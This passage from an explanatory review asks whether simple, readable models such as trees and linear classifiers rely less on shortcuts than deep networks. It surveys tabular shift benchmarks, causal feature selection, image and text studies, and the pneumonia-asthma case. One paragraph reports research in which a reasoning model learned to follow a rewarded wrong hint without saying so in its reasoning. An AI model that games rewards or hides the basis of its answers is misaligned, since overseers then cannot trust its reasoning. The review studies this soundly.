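Before feature removal, the forest did clearly better than the neural networks under the new conditions on App-Time and TLS-120, and it matched TabICL on App-Ver. On VPN, the two-layer network kept 40% of its original score, compared with 21% for the forest and 8% for TabICL. Random guessing among six equally common services would score about 17, so the forest and TabICL did worse than guessing there. Overall, tree ensembles had a modest advantage, but every model lost at least 60% of its score. None of the three models is readable as a whole, so the results are weak evidence about a short, interpretable tree.

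ShortcutCatcher also found a shortcut that the researchers had not known about. The creators of the two app datasets had tried to prevent shortcuts based on time, but the method removed several TCP checksums early on. The recording devices left calculating checksums to their network hardware, so the recordings contained incorrect values that were identical for every packet in a flow. These values acted as flow numbers, and because the apps had been recorded one after another, ranges of those numbers corresponded to particular apps. Recalculating the checksums broke this link. The surviving features included the length of the fourth packet, which plausibly reflects how an app works.

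The method removes a feature only if that feature fails in the verification set. On TLS-120, removing features did not improve the forest's score on later recordings with their original addresses, because the addresses were still useful there. When the addresses changed, removal raised the score from 9.5 to 20.5. The verification set therefore determines which features count as shortcuts, and here the researchers had simulated a new network by altering fields they already suspected. A real new network might also change packet sizes or window sizes, and the verification set would not reveal this because the researchers had altered the same suspected fields in it.

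After feature removal, the forest scored highest on three datasets and TabICL on App-Time. Some of these differences are too small to rank the models. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the feature removal on App-Ver with five random verification sets of 100 flows each, the forest's final score averaged 31.2 with a spread of 6.6 points. On App-Time, the forest's score rose from 26.5 to 30.9, slightly above TabICL's, when they considered three features for removal at each step instead of five.

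## Do tree models hold up better on other tabular data when conditions change?

On medical, financial and census tables, tree ensembles are usually among the most accurate models both before and after conditions change. Their advantage after a change seems to come mostly from starting out more accurate, and there is little evidence that they lose less accuracy than other models. These benchmarks also provide little direct evidence about shortcuts, since accuracy can fall for other reasons. In the clearest test of a shortcut outside network traffic, tree ensembles and a neural network lost about the same amount.

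### Columns that carry no information

One argument for trees is that they ignore useless columns. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared random forests and boosted trees with four neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly using up to 10,000 training records. The tree ensembles stayed ahead however many settings the researchers tried, up to about 400 for each model on each dataset. The researchers then altered the data to find out why. Deleting the least important columns narrowed the gap between the trees and the simpler networks, and adding columns of random noise widened it.

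A tree tests one column at a time, so it can ignore a noise column by never splitting on it. A standard network starts by mixing all the columns. It learns equally well from *rotated* data, in which each column is a weighted mixture of the original ones, so it gains nothing from having "age" and "weight" in separate columns. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a theorem that, in the worst case, the number of examples such a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns. When they rotated their datasets at random, the ranking reversed, with networks beating trees.

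This is good evidence about noise, but it doesn't show that trees resist shortcuts. The added columns had no correlation with the label, whereas a shortcut is informative in training. The test records also came from the same source as the training records. In the twenty-patient table, choosing splits by information gain would keep a column of coin flips out of the tree, because its gain would be close to zero, but the same rule puts the scanner at the top, with a gain of 0.53 bits.

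### Accuracy before and after a shift

*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022), the first large comparison of robustness on tabular data, looked at subgroups of people. The researchers tested 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, with tasks such as predicting income, diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The models included four tree ensembles, logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, and networks trained with methods meant to protect the worst-off group. The researchers trained more than 340,000 versions of these models. They divided each dataset into four groups using two attributes, usually race and sex, and measured accuracy in each group.

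Gardner and colleagues compared the most accurate version of each model. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the tree ensembles' worst-group accuracy was at least as good as any other model's on every dataset, even though nothing in their training protected small groups. But overall and worst-group accuracy were strongly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and models. Gardner and colleagues think the trees' robustness probably follows from their strong overall performance, although they could not rule out a special advantage of trees or of averaging many models.

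Grouping people by race and sex can also fail to reveal a shortcut. In the twenty-patient table, the scanner rule is right for 90% of the patients on each scanner, so grouping by scanner alone would make the rule look sound. Its failures appear only when patients are also grouped by diagnosis.

The same team then built TableShift, a benchmark of 15 tasks in which the test records come from a different population than the training records. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods, including three boosted-tree systems, several neural networks and techniques for making networks more robust. The table shows how much accuracy the best boosted-tree model lost on some of the tasks.

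| Prediction | What differs in the shifted test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated credit risk | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
| High blood lead in a child | Household poverty | −5.1 |
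| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | −2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | −1.3 |

No method consistently beat the boosted trees under the shift. In-distribution and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and models. A model's in-distribution accuracy and the change in how common each label was together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. The methods designed for robustness somewhat narrowed the gap between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, but mainly by lowering in-distribution accuracy.

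That leaves very little for the kind of model to explain. However, most of the variation is between tasks, where losses range from about 1 point to 34, so a consistent difference of a point or two between trees and networks would hardly affect the 99% figure. TableShift is therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage for trees than against a small one. It also included no linear model or single decision tree, so it provides no evidence about models that a person can read.

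### Four causes of the same drop

Accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In the following invented cases, the accuracy of a rule for predicting fractures falls by 12 percentage points when a second hospital starts using it.

| What changes | Details | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common fractures are | The rule catches 65% of fractures and correctly clears 95% of other patients. The share of patients with a fracture rises from 10% to 50%. | 92% | 80% |
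| Who the patients are | The rule is right for 90% of younger patients and 60% of older ones. The share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%. | 84% | 72% |
| What counts as a fracture | The rule reports a fracture for the 12% of patients with a hairline crack. Doctors at the second hospital do not count these cracks. | 90% | 78% |
| What the scanner indicates | The rule follows the scanner, which matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients at the first hospital and 78% at the second. | 90% | 78% |

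Researchers call the first case *label shift* and the second *covariate shift*. The last two are forms of *concept shift*, in which the same inputs go with different labels. Only the scanner case involves a shortcut, so it is the only one where relying less on one feature would have prevented the loss.

Most of TableShift's largest losses resemble the first case. The size of the loss correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common each label was, and the four tasks with the largest changes included the top three in the table above. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the losses and concept shift. Their exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift might explain most of what label shift did not.

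In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations. They found, by contrast, that the most common type was concept shift, a change in the link between inputs and label. They warn that earlier findings about how well algorithms perform can fail under concept shift. Their testbed, WhyShift, labels the type of each shift and identifies the kinds of record for which this link changes most. This comes closer to identifying shortcuts, but concept shift includes both failed shortcuts and changes in how the label is defined, so someone still has to work out which one occurred.

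In-distribution and shifted accuracy are strongly correlated in TableShift, which suggests that few of its tasks have a dominant shortcut that reverses, although weaker shortcuts could still be present. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) showed that this correlation is not strongly positive in benchmarks where a spurious correlation reverses. The earlier example with three signs of a fracture shows why. The tree with the highest in-distribution accuracy gave more weight to the scanner than a majority vote of the signs did, and it was less accurate in use.

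### Pretrained models for tables

TableShift did not test *tabular foundation models* such as TabPFN and TabICL, which are neural networks pretrained on very large numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Given a labelled training table and new records, such a model predicts the new records' labels without updating its weights. These models often beat boosted trees in ordinary tests, but not under every shift. On some network traffic datasets, TabICL's performance fell more than a random forest's.

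Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks (loan repayment, childhood lead and voting). AUC generally fell under the shift, by between 0.003 and 0.060. As in the original benchmark, models that did better in distribution also tended to do better out of distribution. Models pretrained on different kinds of data had similar drops, and the researchers concluded that foundation models have no inherent robustness advantage. One of the nine, Mitra, was pretrained partly on artificial data generated by tree ensembles, but it had the largest drop on loan repayment, so learning from tree-like patterns did not protect it there.

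These smaller losses are in AUC, so they cannot be compared directly with the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lose on the loan task. AUC depends only on how a model ranks positive cases against negative ones, so a change in how common positive cases are does not affect it. In the first fracture example, accuracy falls by 12 points while AUC stays the same. The loan task has one of the largest label shifts in TableShift, so a model could lose a lot of accuracy there but little AUC. Loza and colleagues ran no tree models of their own, so their results cannot show whether foundation models or trees lose more.

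Average accuracy can also be high when accuracy for one group is low. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports that TabPFN, tested on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, had an average accuracy of 79.6% within states and 78.2% across them, but a worst-group accuracy of only 66.8% and 64.2%. The drop from moving to another state was therefore much smaller than the gap between the average and the worst group. A newer version, TabPFN-3.5, improved worst-group accuracy by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. Adapting TabPFN to protect the worst group raised it to 71.1% within states and 68.3% across them, but in Massachusetts the same adaptation lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

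### Breaking only the shortcut

Tanaka and colleagues' study comes closest to isolating a shortcut in tabular data. Its models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will perform better. Both algorithms search for the lowest point of a mathematical function, using only which of two points is lower and not by how much. Stretching the scale of the function's values without changing their order therefore doesn't change how the algorithms behave.

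The researchers confirmed that the correct answer stayed the same on all 240 test problems after this stretching. Only 23 of the 59 input features changed, so any loss of accuracy had to come from how the models used those 23.

The fall in R² from 0.85 to 0.23 in the first section was for a neural network called RealMLP. Tanaka and colleagues repeated the test with a random forest and XGBoost. The table gives R² for each. "Ranks only" means the researchers replaced each function value with its position in the order before calculating the features, so stretching could not affect them.

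| Test | RealMLP | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, original problems | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| All features, stretched problems | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| All features, average of four other kinds of stretching | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Only the 36 features that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Ranks only | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the main test the tree ensembles lost slightly more than the network, but the difference is too small to rank them. When the researchers drew the random stretching four more times, the network's R² ranged from −0.04 to 0.13. With the other kinds of stretching, the three models were almost equal. The choice of features mattered far more than the model. When given only ranks, every model scored at least 0.61 on both the original and the stretched problems.

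The three models still did poorly when the researchers supplied the robust, rank-based features alongside the original ones, scoring only 0.25, 0.16 and 0.18 on the stretched problems. The original features were better predictors in training, so the models kept using them. Adding stretched copies of the training problems worked better, raising R² with the original features under the four other kinds of stretching to 0.58 for the network, 0.50 for the forest and 0.52 for XGBoost. These scores exceed those for the 36 unchanging features, which suggests that the other 23 also carry some information that remains valid.

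Tanaka and colleagues also derive how reliance on a shortcut turns into error. In use, once the shortcut carries no information beyond the core features, a model's expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

Here h is the model's prediction, y is the true value, and h̄ is the prediction averaged over the shortcut's possible values while the core features stay fixed. The last term is the error due to the shortcut alone. Suppose we code a fracture as 1 and no fracture as 0, and apply the scanner rule at a hospital where the scanner doesn't help predict fractures. The rule's average prediction h̄ is 0.5, so each term equals 0.25, and they add up to its 50% error rate. The formula is the same for every kind of model, so a tree reduces the last term only if its predictions vary less with the shortcut, and in this study they apparently did not.

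This evidence is limited to one pair of algorithms and 24 families of mathematical functions, and none of the three models is readable as a whole. Removing the shortcut also did not protect the models from other changes. When tested on a family of functions missing from training, every version had a negative R², meaning it did worse than always guessing the average.

### Keeping only causal features

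One way to choose features is to keep only those that cause the outcome, which would also make models shorter and easier to read. In theory, causes still predict the outcome when other things change. A model based on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error if the data include every cause of the outcome and the new conditions can alter the features but not the process that produces the outcome.

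In some experiments, models restricted to stable or causal relationships held up better when conditions changed. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) used gene activity data from experiments that directly altered individual genes. When the altered gene was correlated with the target gene but did not affect it, models limited to relationships that stayed stable made less severe mistakes than a model fitted to all the data together. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) simulated the prediction of lung cancer risk. A model with causal constraints had a higher error than one without them on data like its training data, but a lower error when the correlations between features changed.

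Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the rule on 16 real tasks, 14 of them from TableShift. They used published research and expert advice to sort each task's features by their relationship to the outcome. For example, they classed education and past smoking as causes of diabetes, and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity as only arguably a cause, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on each set of features.

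In all 16 tasks, models trained on every feature were the most accurate both before and after the shift, within the margin of error. Models trained on the broader set of arguably causal features came next, and those trained on the strict set of causes did worst. In seven tasks, the strict models did little more than predict the more common label. The models with every feature lost significantly less accuracy under the shift in seven tasks. The strict models lost clearly less only when predicting death in hospital, where the model simply predicted that patients would survive. Even adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy after the shift in all five tasks where the researchers tried it.

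The result seriously weakens the idea that limiting a table model to a short list of trusted causes makes it safer. But Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that it does not show shortcuts are harmless. They re-examined three of the tasks where causal features had done especially badly. Many of the features labelled as causes, such as place of birth for income, were among those whose link to the outcome changed most between populations. For many of the non-causal features, that link barely changed, so they were not shortcuts by the definition used here.

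Machlanski and colleagues also simulated data in which the causal features should win:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

Here x is a cause, r is a set of non-causal features, a and b are fixed weights, and s is the strength of the non-causal link. In training, s was 1. The model with all the features did better when s was also 1 in the test, and the model with only x did better when s was −1.

The same equation shows how large the shift must be for the causal model to do better. Assume that x and r are independent, and let B be the average squared size of b·r. Ignoring noise, the expected squared error is (1 − s)²B for the full model and s²B for the causal model. These are equal at s = 0.5, so the full model is better as long as the non-causal features keep more than half of their original strength. If their link to the outcome disappears (s = 0), the full model's error is B and the causal model's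 is zero. If the link fully reverses (s = −1), the full model's error is 4B and the causal model's is B. Dropping non-causal features is therefore worthwhile only when a large shift is expected.

Unmeasured causes complicate the choice further. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes the success of the full models to hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome, and that differ between populations. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rose with a feature within each population, but a linear model fitted to all the populations together learned the opposite trend. Adding a column with information about the hidden factor improved predictions in new populations. The scanner was useful in the same way when a hospital dropped bone density from its rule, because it stood in for the missing measurement. Whether such a substitute helps or harms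 predictions depends on whether its link to the missing factor holds in the new place.

Even a true cause can behave like a shortcut. The task with the largest loss in TableShift is predicting students' answers. One of its features is the skill that a question tests, such as rounding, which surely affects whether a student gets the question right. Nastl and Hardt tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. The only subsets that clearly beat the full set in new conditions were for this task, and all of them left out the skill.

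## What do comparisons on images and text show?

A decision tree can compete with a deep network on a hospital table or packet headers because each column has a fixed meaning, but a pixel does not. A test such as "pixel 417 is brighter than 112" may check a horse's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and moving the camera slightly can change the result. A decision tree on raw pixels is therefore too inaccurate to replace a deep network, whether or not it relies on shortcuts. A tree that tests single letters of a sentence has the same problem.

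Simple models can classify images well when people have already marked what the images contain. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, hired workers to mark 18 attributes, such as wings, wheels and horns, on about 26,000 photographs of ten kinds of object. A linear classifier that received only those marks classified the object correctly 93.3% of the time. Hand-marking is rarely practical, so the simple models compared with deep networks are usually linear classifiers on features that engineers designed, on word counts, or on the records that accompany an image. These comparisons usually change both the input and the model, so it is hard to tell which caused a difference.

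### Horses and a source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known case in which the shallower model relied more on a shortcut. It compares two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The first uses *Fisher vectors*, which summarise how edge patterns at many points in a greyscale image differ from 256 typical patterns. It computes these summaries for the whole image and for seven parts of it, and a linear classifier then weighs them. The second is a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and trained further on PASCAL photographs.

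The table gives each classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks the photographs that contain an object above those that don't.

| Object | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 20 | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The Fisher vector model and the deep network performed almost equally well on horses, but they relied on different parts of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced each score back through the model and divided it among the pixels. The network's score came mostly from the horse and rider. The Fisher vector score often came from the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small source tag from the same website. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag.

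The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it a horse. These edits show that the tag could decide a prediction, but not how often it did. The tag can't explain the whole score, since four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have it. In some of those, the classifier used the hurdles at riding events.

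The pattern extended beyond horses. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, an earlier paper from the same team, measured the use of context as

μ = (average relevance of pixels outside the object) / (average relevance of pixels inside it)

where a pixel's relevance is its share of the score, and only positive shares count. The Fisher vector classifier generally had the higher ratio, especially for boats and aeroplanes, which it recognised largely by water and sky. Shown a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane".

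The network also used a shortcut. It required square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating their border pixels. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network learned to use it to recognise them. The researchers missed this when they inspected individual results by eye, and found it only when they grouped the network's heatmaps automatically.

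### Depth or pretraining?

Bach and colleagues partly attributed the network's lower reliance on the tag to its depth, writing that the Fisher vector model "compensates its lack of depth" by using context. The 2019 paper gives more weight to other causes. PASCAL is small and lacks diversity, whereas the network had already learned about zebras and sorrel horses in many settings from ImageNet. The Fisher vector method also computes separate features for each part of the image, which makes a tag that always sits in one corner easy to use.

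The two systems also used different image sizes. The Fisher vector classifier took images up to 480 pixels wide, while the network took images 227 pixels wide, in which a small tag may be hard to detect. The network was also trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL rather than the 2007 one. Isolating the effect of depth would require training the same network from random weights on the same photographs and at the same resolution as the Fisher vector classifier. Because both papers compare the Fisher vectors only with a pretrained network, their result is good evidence about how the complete systems compare, but only weak evidence about depth.

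The shallow system was not interpretable either. Its linear classifier combined about 330,000 weighted numbers per image, based on Bach and colleagues' formula, and people found the tag using the same heatmap method they used on the network.

Pretraining does not always direct a network towards the object, either. Moayeri and colleagues added noise to either the object or the background and compared the damage:

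relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_f) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_b is accuracy with a noisy background, a_f is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is their average. If a model scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, its sensitivity is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. A negative value means background noise reduced accuracy more than object noise did.

The networks compared all scored above 90% on clean photographs. Those pretrained by *contrastive* methods, which learn by matching related images or images with captions, depended relatively more on the background than networks pretrained on labels. ResNets trained for robustness on deliberately distorted images did too. Background noise differs from a shortcut that fails, but the result shows that networks of similar depth and accuracy can use quite different evidence.

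The shortcuts a network can learn also depend on its type. The network that learned to tell stars from moons by their location had three fully connected layers, with a separate weight for every position. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in the image, could not have learned that shortcut.

### Radiographs and hospital records

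In the hip-fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues, a logistic regression on the hospital's process records predicted fractures better than the image model did. Adding the image to those records did not improve the AUC.

That result alone doesn't show that the image model used the same information, but two other findings make it likely. First, all 19 patient and process variables could be predicted from the image better than chance, and 15 of them were significantly associated with fracture. Second, the image model failed on the matched test set, where those associations were gone.

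Badgeley and colleagues also report in their preprint how many patients the model flagged at the best threshold for each test set. These thresholds were nearly the same across the sets, and about half the images in each set showed a fracture.

| How the researchers chose the images without fractures | Fractures flagged | Non-fractures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75% | 23% |
| Matched on age and sex | 78% | 34% |
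| Matched on all patient variables | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and process variables | 74% | 63% |

The model flagged about the same share of fractures each time, but it raised more false alarms as the patients without fractures came to resemble those with fractures in age, symptoms and handling by the hospital. One would expect this from a model that detects the kind of patient and the kind of visit.

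The image still appears to add useful information to the records. Adding it to the patient and process variables combined raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91 and the area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure when a condition is rare, from 0.14 to 0.40.

### One line for many kinds of model

Both studies concern a single dataset. For a broader comparison, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test against its in-distribution accuracy. On many of the shifts, the points fell close to a single line:

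Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

Φ⁻¹ is the *probit* transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit was often almost perfect, as the R² values show.

| Training data | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | New pictures collected in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
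| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Logistic regression, nearest neighbours and kernel methods fell on the same line as deep networks. The models tested also included random forests. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

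If two models are on the same line, the one that is more accurate in distribution is also more accurate after the shift, but it can lose more accuracy. With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model with 70% accuracy falls to 64%, one with 95% falls to 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to 95%. The weakest model loses fewer points than the middle one but is still by far the least accurate. A simple model's small drop is therefore poor evidence of robustness unless the comparison is with a complex model of equal in-distribution accuracy.

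Simple models were neither unusually robust nor unusually fragile on these shifts. Pretraining made more difference. Pretrained networks followed a different line from those trained from scratch on the wildlife photographs, but both groups followed the same line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite images.

### Where the line breaks

The exceptions are more relevant to shortcuts. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between accuracy on slides from the training hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

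Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the line reflects the choice of tests, because many popular benchmarks don't shift any spurious correlation enough to lower the accuracy of a model that relies on it. If they are right, we can't use Miller and colleagues' result, or the similar one from TableShift, to judge whether simple models rely less on shortcuts.

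A line can also hide failures within a test. Suppose a shortcut works in 80% of the test photographs and fails in the other 20%. One model scores 80% where the shortcut works and 60% where it fails, for an average of 76%. A second scores 90% and 40%, for an average of 80%. The second looks more robust overall, but it is 20 points worse where the shortcut fails. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a search method that finds such subsets in widely used benchmarks. They report that the photographs in a subset share recognisable content, which makes it less likely that the search picked them out by chance.

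Higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower accuracy on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicted the label. With correct labels, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy. The researchers then corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every corrupted label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. Among networks that did not fit them all, because they were narrower, more heavily penalised or stopped early, the relationship stayed positive but weaker. Neither the label noise nor the shortcut reversed the relationship alone.

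Their theory suggests why a short rule might help. Consider a linear classifier that gives weight to n irrelevant features, and a shift that alters only those. Under certain conditions, the chance that the shift overturns a positive prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the irrelevant features, γ measures how directly the shift pushes against those weights, σ is the shift's random spread, and C is the classifier's highest score. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 5, the minimum is 46% for 20 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. Many small dependences can thus add up to an almost certain error.

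This supports limiting a model's capacity when labels are noisy and the model would otherwise memorise them, much as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with rare groups. But limited capacity helps because the model uses few irrelevant features, and a one-feature rule based on the scanner still fails.

### Answering without the premise

Text has a counterpart to the hospital records. MultiNLI, the sentence pairs on which TinyBERT learned its shortcuts, tests *natural language inference*. The first sentence in each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. A *partial-input baseline* is a model that receives only part of the question, such as the hypothesis. If the hypothesis contained no clue to the label, a model given only the hypothesis could do no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time.

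Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and short phrases of the hypothesis. It classified about 67% of the examples correctly in SNLI, a widely used dataset, and 53% in MultiNLI. The clues came from how workers wrote hypotheses for each label after seeing a premise. An easy way to contradict a scene is to write that nobody is there, so words like "nobody" became a sign of contradiction. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that a model without the premise did better than always guessing the most common answer on several of the ten datasets they tried.

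These results show that a model can score well above chance on such a dataset without comparing the two sentences. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether deep networks that read both sentences use the same clues as their simple classifier by scoring the networks separately on the questions that the classifier got wrong. The networks did much worse on these questions than on the rest, which suggests that they had used the same clues. This is not conclusive, because questions without an obvious clue may also be harder in other ways.

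A partial-input baseline can also perform poorly on a flawed dataset, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. For example, the shortcut in HANS is the overlap between the two sentences, which a model can't detect from only one of them. Similarly, in the hospital with two rooms, neither the room nor the shift predicts anything alone.

### Do larger language models resist shortcuts?

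BERT-base avoided the word-overlap shortcut more often than the much smaller TinyBERT did. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) attributed such resistance to pretrained models' ability to generalise well from the few training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. When those examples were too scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

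Later language models often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in such examples. For instance, they added a particular word to every example with one label, then put the same word in a test question with a different label. Accuracy fell, and it tended to fall more for larger models than for smaller ones of the same family. This may be because larger models are better at picking up any pattern in the prompt, including accidental ones.

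The models in that test are several generations old. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, again found that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts, but that asking a model to reason step by step reduced its use of them.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues trained a reasoning model in artificial settings where the prompt hinted at a wrong answer and the training rewarded that answer. The model learned to choose the hinted answer more than 99% of the time. This shows that a capable model will learn a shortcut when training consistently rewards it, but the case was deliberately extreme, with a perfectly reliable hint, so it gives no estimate of how often shortcuts affect ordinary use.

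None of these experiments included a model that a person could read. A word-count classifier can't follow a pattern in a prompt, so it can't do the task, and it is immune to Tang and colleagues' shortcut just as a shallow tree is immune to the room rota.

### A random forest that never sees the picture

Researchers now use simple models to audit benchmarks. Many benchmarks for models that handle both images and text can be partly solved without the images. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers check for this before release. They divide the test questions into several parts, train a model on all but one part without the images, and test it on the remaining part. They repeat this until every part has been left out once.

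Brown and colleagues audit benchmarks mainly with a large language model that receives only the text. They also use a random forest trained on hand-made features of the questions, which is faster and lets designers see which features it used. Either model can learn patterns in the answers, for example if most questions about the number of chairs in a room have the answer "four". Brown and colleagues found such patterns in all four benchmarks they examined. When they removed the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding from video, the performance gap between models with and without access to the video widened.

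The forest's success doesn't show whether the deep model relies on the same clue. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 two-choice questions, and a forest without the pictures gets 700 right. One deep model uses the pictures instead of the forest's clue and gets 800 right. Another follows the clue except on a third of the 300 questions where the clue is wrong, so it also gets 800 right. On 1,000 new questions where the clue is right only half the time, the first model would still get 800 right, while the second would get 500 plus a third of the other 500, or about 667.

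The auditing forest learned its clue from the benchmark's answers, which the model under test should never have seen. That model can use the clue only if it learned the same pattern elsewhere, perhaps from training data produced by the same process. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to keep the question fixed and replace the picture with one that changes the correct answer. A model that relies on the clue will tend to repeat its old answer.

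## Does being able to read a model help people find and remove a shortcut?

Trees and linear models often use a shortcut as readily as deep networks do. A readable model might still be safer if someone reads it, recognises the shortcut and removes it before the model is used. The best-known example comes from a medical project in which the readable models had also learned the shortcut.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

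*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a system that learned readable rules, and one of these rules predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma.

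Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But the model was meant to predict risk before admission. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because their predicted risk was low, those patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk. This made asthma an unusual shortcut feature, because acting on the model's predictions would break the link between asthma and low risk. Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because the asthmatic patients among them had received the same care.

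The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the pattern as well. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma column or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

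Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients and 46 features, with a *generalised additive model*. This kind of model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

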